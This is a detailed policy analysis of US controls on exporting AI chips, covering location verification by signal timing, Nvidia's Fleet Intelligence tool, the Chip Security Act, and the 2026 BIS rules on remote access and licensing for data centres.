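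Unlike paperwork, a tracker can show that a particular server has entered China. But officials have to suspect a shipment before they can put a tracker in it, and a tracker in the packaging is useful only while the server stays in its box. Company-1's logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers before sending them to China. The Justice Department's announcements of the Super Micro and Texas cases do not mention trackers, although investigators would have good reason not to disclose them.

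Shipping records have the clearest link to a known case, since the Atlanta seizure involved misclassified goods. However, the public documents do not show whether an agent noticed the error in the records or already had reason to inspect the shipment. Visits also helped. The undercover agent in New Jersey saw the relabelling as it happened, which an announced inspection would probably have missed. In the Super Micro case, the charges included an attempt to deceive a visiting officer. Bank transfers, private messages and camera footage helped prosecutors show who was involved, but investigators usually obtain such evidence after they have a suspect.

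None of these announcements credits a tip or a company's own disclosure, though prosecutors often protect informants. The staged inspections also show that an officer on an official visit may see the right number of servers with the right labels and still be looking at replicas, a limit that auditors had not measured. Switching on a sample would reveal non-working copies, but it takes more time and expertise than counting servers. Members of Congress have proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are.

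## Checking where AI chips are

The replica servers in the Super Micro case may have looked real to a visitor, but a machine that does not work cannot reply to a message over the internet. Most American proposals for location verification (any method of establishing where an exported chip is) therefore rely on signal timing, in which a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the chips to their destination, accounting for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, but nobody can do that for millions of chips a year.

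### Timing a signed reply

Researchers call the computers that send these messages landmark servers. Each check has four steps:

1. The landmark server picks a new random number, sends it to the chip and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it. (A digital signature is a calculation that requires the secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check the result.)
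3. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the record for that chip.
4. The server works out how far away the chip could be, given the time the reply took.

Because the number is new each time, a cheat cannot record an old reply and play it back. The calculation in the last step is

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The table applies the same calculation in reverse to a server in Singapore.

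| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Shortest possible round trip by fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3 milliseconds |
| Jakarta | 890 km | 9 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14 milliseconds |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 milliseconds |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 milliseconds |

A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. But real replies take longer than these minimums, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. The chip also needs time to sign its reply, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance. The checker can subtract the signing time only if it is sure that nobody can produce the signature faster.

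Suppose a chip in Bangkok has a poor connection and takes 30 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. Judging by that delay alone, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of Singapore, including in Shenzhen. A server in Bangkok might get a response from the same chip in two milliseconds, which would rule out Shenzhen. For this reason, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes placing landmark servers in or near the main data-centre hubs. BIS would periodically ask exporters or end users to have their chips contact the nearest one.

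The chip's holder can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. Someone in Kuala Lumpur could hold back a reply for 40 milliseconds, but that would only make the chip look farther away. To make a chip in Shenzhen look closer, its holder would need the reply to arrive sooner. A relay in Singapore would not help, because it would have to send the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature to come back.

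Radio and laser signals travel through air or space at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre. At that speed a reply from Shenzhen could reach Singapore in about 17 milliseconds. A cautious checker would use the higher speed, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply from 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres, still well short of the Chinese mainland.

A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one could come from a smuggled chip or from an honest owner with a slow connection. The test works less well near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so even a two-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not prove that a chip was in Vietnam.

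Using several servers can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within the maximum distance of each. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical method that uses past timings for each server to draw regions where the chip is likely to be, then picks the most likely location overall. This should be more precise but loses some protection against cheating. A holder who adds different delays to replies to different servers could shift the estimated location, but could not make the chip appear to be within a server's distance limit when it is actually farther away. The paper suggests checking the result against data from internet providers, but describes that data as insufficient on its own.

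### The chip's secret key

Signal timing shows where a key is. If someone copied the key out of a chip in Shenzhen and put it in a small computer in Singapore, that computer could answer the server in a millisecond, and the server would record the chip as being in Singapore, where it was supposed to be.

Each chip has its own key, so a smuggling network would have to extract thousands of them. But smugglers have the chips and can spend months taking a few apart to find a method that works on the rest. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract the keys. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and report up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests.

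A small test can't show whether the chips in a large fleet can all be told apart. Suppose any two chips had a one in 10,000 chance of looking identical. A test of 20 chips would probably find no identical pairs, but in a fleet of 100,000, each chip would look identical to about ten others.

Modern Nvidia chips already have the signing feature, which companies use commercially to confirm that a chip is genuine. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated signal timing on the H100. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that a software-only system seemed feasible and fairly cheap, and that the method was much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

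Chips in a training run need fast links to one another but can work without an internet connection, so a smuggler can keep them offline, where they can't reply to location checks. Unlike a relocation detector on a machine tool, signal timing does not stop the chip from working, so it is useful against such a smuggler only if someone acts when a chip stops replying.

### CSET's comparison of methods

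In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough public comparison of methods for checking where chips are. They examined five groups of methods and judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the paper to Tavenner.

| Method | How it establishes location | Does it meet all four criteria? |
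|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips away for examination | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the equipment on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation by satellite | GPS or a similar system gives a position | No |
| Geolocation by network | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
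| Geolocation by signal timing | The delay in a chip's reply limits its distance | Yes |

All the rejected methods failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. For example, an owner can stage a video or feed false data into an inventory, and a transmitter can imitate the weak signals from GPS satellites. The CSET researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, of which there are currently two.

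The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling how much inspections and signal timing would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. In every scenario, signal timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections.

This is a strong result for a model, though it comes from simulated scenarios rather than observations of smugglers. Signal timing is cheaper than inspection because another check costs almost nothing once the landmark servers are running, while an inspector has to travel to every site. But how many diverted chips either method would detect depends on how smugglers respond, and nobody has yet tested signal timing against people determined to defeat it.

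CSET's cost comparison concludes that the best system would probably combine signal timing with a small number of inspections. The two work well together because an inspector can test chips that have stopped responding or returned odd results. At a site that should hold 10,000 chips, if 5 percent were missing or replaced by replicas, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.5 percent were missing or replaced, the chance would fall to about 26 percent. The inspector could also have each sampled chip sign a random number on the spot, to rule out replicas.

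Feldgoise acknowledged that signal timing has "serious limitations that reduce its usefulness". One is precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts it at about 20 miles at best. A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small delays affect the estimate. At this precision the method can usually identify the country, but it cannot tell a licensed data centre from another across town.

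The researchers also set modest goals for location verification. They expect it to give BIS leads to investigate and to make smuggling more expensive, since smugglers would have to pay to get round it. Feldgoise said these costs could deter some smuggling, but that how much was "unknowable".

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can estimate where its chips are. It announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor chips across their data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the service became generally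 available for free in May 2026.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to combat smuggling. It said it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would continue its own visits to customers after shipment.

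The tool is software, although *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) described it as location tracking at the hardware level. It collects telemetry (readings) from the servers and uses it with signal delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that the tool monitors the GPUs' health and checks their integrity cryptographically. The IAPS report says that signal timing will reportedly start with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. If so, the tool may be less useful for the older chips that many operators still run.

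Nvidia manages the service, and operators can use it to see their own chips. The announcement describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". This wording suggests that BIS would see the results when it audited a customer. The announcement does not mention a direct feed to the government or a commitment by Nvidia to report suspicious readings. BIS would then be relying on customers to present measurements made by Nvidia.

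Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen if a chip stopped reporting. Nvidia could refuse further sales or support, as it already refuses to supply companies on its do-not-ship list. But it would first have to decide which cases to investigate. If 5 percent of 100,000 chips broke down or went offline in a year, 5,000 chips, or almost 100 a week, would stop reporting without any smuggling. Smuggling might leave a different pattern, such as every server from one order stopping at the same time.

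Servers that go straight from a warehouse to China, as Company-1's allegedly did, might never run the software. To catch this, Nvidia would need to know which chips should have registered and by when, which is difficult when the chips pass through several resellers. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, and a smuggler can claim to be a company buying servers for its own use, which would be exempt.

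The tool also covers few chips at present. It covers more than 100,000, which is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025, and the operators who installed it while it was voluntary were unlikely to be smugglers.

Nvidia has some power over neoclouds because they depend on it for chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Losing that status could be a serious penalty for a company that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it would matter far less to a company set up to make one purchase.

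### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a legal duty to verify chips' locations since May 2025, when Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the first version covered the most powerful AI chips and the computers containing them, under two entries on the US control list. It would have required each product to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

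The bill gained some support that July, when the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore using location verification features. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips ended up after the first export.

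The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main terms:

- Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary must require a security mechanism on covered chips.
- The duty applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.
- The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible at that date.
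- The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site count.

The law would therefore not necessarily require signal timing. Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal experience, reads the list as giving the Commerce Department a choice of about four mechanisms to require. One practical advantage is that a data centre that stays offline for security reasons could have audits instead.

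Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The alleged use of replicas in the Super Micro case supports her point. Commerce could fix this problem by requiring short-notice visits in the rules. She also objects that the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version. The deadlines are upper limits, so the rule could come sooner, but even then it would not apply to a chip already in China unless somebody exported or transferred it again.

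In autumn 2026 the bill's supporters tried to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that his approval allowed lawmakers to include them in the defence bill.

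A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. The bill would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House had not yet voted on it but could do so as early as that week, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the measures within days. Nvidia had led a successful effort to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill.

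### The dispute over tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, says that when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

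Foster made the claim in an MIT Technology Review interview, which Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises. He said that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster also has an interest in showing that his bill is practical. But less than three weeks after the interview appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require a location tool for a class of customers. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though the association is still right that nobody has tested tracking against smugglers.

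Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* makes a broader objection, that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complex and often opaque installations. It adds that a chip's location means little by itself. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers, or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

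The first part of this argument is weaker than the second. A signal-timing check identifies the chip by its own key, so the checker does not need to know which rack or server contains it. BIS would not need a continuous record of the chip's position either, because a few checks a month could reveal that it had left the region. The point about context is correct, and better location data would not solve that problem, because a remote customer in China can use chips that never leave Singapore.

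Supporters reply that a method can be useful even if some smugglers get round it, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that one is worth having if it makes evasion sufficiently more expensive. That is reasonable, provided BIS does not treat a good result as proof of where the chips are. If officials stopped visiting sites with good results, a smuggler who had copied the keys would be less likely to be caught than before.

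#### Security and privacy

Nvidia's public position on built-in controls is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Either could help a hacker who found it, and customers might not trust chips that contained one.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, answers that the law "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) So Commerce could not use the Act to demand a kill switch, but the clause would not stop a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily.

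Signal timing only requires the chip to receive a number and return a signed reply, so it needs neither a kill switch nor access to a customer's work. But the software handling this exchange could contain mistakes, like any other software that accepts messages from outside. The risk is smaller if independent engineers can examine the code. Nvidia has released Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project, but the published code runs on customers' machines and doesn't show what Nvidia does with the data it receives.

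Privacy depends on which method a company uses. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that signal timing can confirm a chip's location without sending any additional data. It also argues that the Act would make companies report possible diversion without handing over customers' information. Whoever checks the location would still learn when the chip was online and roughly where.

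Fleet Intelligence raises a stronger privacy concern because it also collects information about how the machines are running. Power or activity readings could show when a customer was busy, even without revealing what it was computing. Those affected include companies that rent the chips and never agreed to Nvidia's terms. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, advises such tenants on what to clarify. A separate location service used only for export control could collect much less.

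#### Sales and Chinese suspicion

Tracking could also reduce American firms' sales if buyers choose another supplier or if checks slow down deliveries. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers and has a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks, but he welcomed Fleet Intelligence if it would help them get approval. Buyers who can prove where their chips are might face fewer delays.

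Supporters of the Act doubt that many buyers could switch to other suppliers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Those figures are for around 2025, and the argument will weaken as Huawei and other Chinese firms expand. Some of the lost sales would be to smugglers, and the Act is meant to prevent those sales.

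The Chinese government has treated American proposals to track exported chips as evidence against chips that American companies sell legally in China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20, but they also wanted those companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of tracking mattered.

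The Act's clause on kill switches is unlikely to reassure Beijing, because it only limits what the Commerce Department can demand under one law and does not give Chinese engineers a way to check what is inside an American chip. Even if Nvidia published the verification software and let outsiders test it, a government that suspects a hidden function in the hardware would have little reason to accept the published code as complete.

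## Licence rules on who may use AI chips

Even a perfect location check cannot show who is using a chip over a network. A Malaysian company could install 1,000 H100s at the address given on its order and rent them all to a Chinese AI company that could not legally import them. Since 19 November 2026, US rules have required a licence for large arrangements of this kind.

### Renting and owning chips abroad

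Until then, US export controls covered the chips but not the rental of their computing power. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS gave an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore rent chips to a company that would have needed a licence to import them.

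A Chinese company could also try to own chips abroad through a subsidiary. BIS had required a licence for such purchases since 2023, but in May 2025 it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and some of the older requirements became uncertain. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had used this uncertainty to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences.

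In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) stated that the licence requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied to any company that was headquartered in China or had an ultimate parent headquartered there. The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using their existing chips until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined the term, so an operator with a Chinese parent could not be sure that the allowance covered it.

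### The threshold in chips

The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates rental by restricting what exported chips may be used for. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre anywhere abroad that gives companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo access to a "significant" volume of computing power. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong.

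"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over the chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. At $281,000 a server, the price implied by Greg Lui's order, they would cost about $27 million. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000, so 334 are enough.

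The threshold limits the combined speed of a customer's chips, regardless of how long the customer uses them. A customer who rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, while one who rents 700 for a year does not, even though the second customer can do far more computing.

An operator might have a data centre with 4,000 H100s and rent 500 to a Beijing laboratory, 300 to a Singapore company owned by a Shenzhen group, and the rest to a Japanese carmaker. The laboratory's chips come to 7.9 million TPP, well below the threshold. With the Singapore company's chips, the total is 12.6 million. The operator therefore has to know who owns the Singapore company and whether to add the two customers' computing power together. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another, so a cautious operator would add them.

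Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily keep them under the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese customers together exceed the threshold, though each alone reaches only about half of it.

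The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, which would make the total easier to count. But a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators, each of which would see only the order it received. None of them would be over the threshold unless their sites counted as linked.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption makes compliance harder to check, because the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, and no one can tell from a customer's name which the customer is doing.

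BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips. Its effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

### Knowledge, and changes after the sale

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer such awareness if a company deliberately ignored the signs. A server maker whose customer advertises to AI companies in Shenzhen can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking who will use the servers.

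A seller that asks who will use the chips and gets a convincing false answer may have no knowledge of the real users. The duty to get a licence then falls on whoever does know. This matters because Nvidia's chips usually pass through several companies before reaching a data centre. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

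The duty to get a licence continues after the chips arrive. US export regulations treat a new use or a new user within the same foreign country as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is. An operator in Japan that bought 1,000 H100s for local customers would need a licence before renting 800 of them to a Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the party holding the chips took part in the original sale.

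The duty also applies to foreign servers that contain American chips. US export controls often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but companies cannot use that exemption for these servers.

### Records of who uses the chips

To tell whether a data centre is over the threshold, a checker has to work out from several kinds of record how many chips Chinese companies can use. The table lists records that cloud companies ordinarily keep or can ask for.

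| Record | What it would show | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and installation records | How many chips of each model the site has | The operator; each seller has records of its own sales |
| Contracts and invoices | How much capacity each customer has reserved | The operator and the customer |
| Company registers and ownership declarations | Where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | The operator, if it asks; some registers are public |
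| Allocation logs | Which account used which chips, and when | The operator |
| Network plans | Whether several sites work as one system | The operator |
| A reseller's customer list | Who uses capacity that a customer has rented out again | The reseller |

The operator holds most of this information, and BIS normally sees it only if the operator applies for a licence, answers questions or shows its records to an official during a visit. An operator that believes it is under the threshold, or pretends to be, has no reason to apply. A visiting official can count the servers but must rely on the operator's logs to learn who has used them.

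Nvidia also has incomplete information. It has its own sales records and, where operators run Fleet Intelligence, data on where the chips are and how they are working, but neither shows who ultimately owns the company renting the chips.

A cloud company's customer check would start with the name on the contract. The cloud company identifies the customer, traces its owners up to the ultimate parent and asks whether the customer will rent the capacity to anyone else. It can then compare the answers with where the payments come from and where users log in. It has to repeat the check when the customer's ownership changes or the customer asks for more chips.

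The rule is hardest to follow when the customer is a reseller, because it covers indirect as well as direct access. An operator that rents 100 servers to a reseller needs to know about the reseller's customers too. The reseller may refuse to name them, for fear that the operator will take its customers. If it does name them, the operator still has to decide whether to believe the list, and the smuggling cases show that some companies will go to great lengths to invent an end user.

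### Existing customers

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". For a growing cloud company, losing access to the next generation of Nvidia chips could cost more than a fine.

The deadline is tight because operators must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. An application that goes through every appeal can take 90 days or longer, so an operator could apply on the first day and still miss the deadline.

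Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS made some "significant but contestable" statements about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies were already using remotely. Companies had relied on BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 that this kind of remote rental needed no licence. If BIS now considers some of those arrangements to have been unlawful from the start, a licence for future use may not protect an operator from penalties for what it has already done.

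### Licences for five countries

Under the second main part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

Several of the known smuggling schemes went through Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. A licence application gives BIS the name of the end user before the chips leave, so BIS can ask questions or send someone to the address. The licence requirement should make false buyers easier to catch, but only if officials have time to investigate, and BIS makes few checks before shipment.

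Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this part. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the exemption depends on monthly reports. These give BIS a regular record of shipments for which it receives no licence applications. An American cloud company in Malaysia still has to consider the separate rule on remote access, because that rule depends on who uses the chips.

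A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence, while a nearby American competitor can install the same servers without one. The exemption has some logic, because BIS can investigate and punish the American company more easily. But the Malaysian government could reasonably object that honest local firms are being penalised for the conduct of smugglers.

BIS is also putting pressure on governments directly. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face consequences such as import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. This gives governments a reason to investigate data centres themselves.

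### H200 sales inside China

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was preparing to restrict rental abroad, it created a legal way to sell some chips of the same class to China. President Trump announced the change on 8 December 2025, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can move data to and from its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory.

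BIS considers these applications case by case if the exporter meets a set of conditions:

- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Pillsbury explains that no company with its headquarters in China may control the laboratory, which can choose a sample from each batch instead of testing every chip.
- **Volume.** Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
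- **Security and customer checks.** The buyer must protect the chips physically and have procedures to stop unauthorised people from using them remotely.
- **Remote users.** The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a list of remote end users.
- **Supply.** The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders.

The testing condition also brings chips made in Taiwan through the United States before they go to China. A 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips took effect on the same day. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) presumes that exporters will have to pay it when they bring the chips in for testing.

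The laboratory test and the volume limit are the easiest conditions to check. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance, and BIS can compare how much Nvidia ships to each of the two countries. But neither check shows who uses the chips after delivery. To learn that, BIS depends on the Chinese buyer's procedures and on a list that goes out of date when the buyer takes on a new customer. As with the machine tools that McDonnell Douglas sold in 1994, companies with an interest in the sale do most of the checking. American officials need the cooperation of China's trade ministry to visit the buyer.

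The volume limit on sales is much higher than the threshold for rental. If American customers received 100,000 H200s, Chinese buyers could receive up to 50,000, about 66 times the number that triggers the licence requirement for remote access. Sales and remote access on this scale both need a licence, so the rules do not strictly contradict each other. But a policy that allows such large sales makes it harder to argue that 760 rented chips in Malaysia are a serious danger. The changes listed in the November rule's summary do not include the H200 policy.

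### Approved data centres

BIS has also tried approving data-centre operators in advance. Its Validated End User programme lets approved foreign companies receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS extended the programme to data centres from 2 October 2024. Operators might have to give details of their customers and security, and the host country's government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe.

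Advance approval suits an operator that expects to buy chips for years. It also gives BIS more leverage over the operator than a single licence would, because losing the approval would affect every later order.

The AI Diffusion Rule revised the scheme in January 2025, according to JD Supra, and the regulations came to include a "universal" approval for companies that operate in many countries. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, still listed the conditions for this approval in August 2026. An approved company had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries or building a data centre in a new one. Companies from certain allied countries could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside a listed group of countries, so a company with 100,000 H100s could place at most 25,000 of them outside that group.

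BIS could check such a limit from an operator's inventory without knowing anything about its customers. However, the November rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, so an operator would have to read the amended regulations before relying on the universal approval or its conditions. The original data-centre scheme is older than the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Nvidia's limit on Chinese revenue

Nvidia set its own terms shortly before the government acted. In early November 2026 it told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue must come from outside China, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, reported. (Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive at about the same time, so he was no longer in charge of Nvidia when he testified to the Senate in December.)

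A revenue limit is simple to check because companies already keep accounts and auditors examine them. But it measures something different from the BIS threshold. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year. A cloud company with annual revenue of $1 billion could earn $490 million from China and still meet Nvidia's requirement. That is a year's rent for about 28,000 H100s, nearly 37 times the BIS threshold. A small company that rented all of its 100 chips to Chinese customers would fail Nvidia's requirement, despite being far below the BIS threshold.

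The result also depends on what counts as Chinese revenue. If a Chinese company pays through its subsidiary in Singapore, an accountant might record the revenue as Singaporean. Nvidia would need to look at the customer's ultimate parent, as BIS does, to count it as Chinese.

Cloud companies had a more immediate complaint. Udinmwen's article quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business". A company that built its data centres for Chinese customers may have loans to repay and no other customers ready to take the capacity. But such companies depend on Nvidia for new chips, so Nvidia's demand gives them a strong reason to find other customers.

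### Arguments over the November rule

Officials argue that controls on shipments achieve little if customers can rent the chips they cannot buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, under an executive order.) BIS argues that rented chips could help train models for developing weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

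This argument is strong for training. A customer can download a model it trained on rented chips, and that model is as useful as one trained on chips the customer owns. The November rule also removed the control-list entry for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the licence for the chips now matters more.

But rental has one advantage for the United States over smuggling, because an operator can close a customer's account, while nobody outside China can easily take back a smuggled chip. If the rule makes lawful rental harder to arrange, some Chinese companies may pay more for smuggled chips instead. How many do depends on how often BIS grants licences and how well it enforces the controls on shipments.

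The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS has to apply the rule, so its licensing staff will now find any practical problems they would have spotted earlier only when they process applications. The extra work could also worsen delays, which exporters were already complaining about before BIS added five countries.

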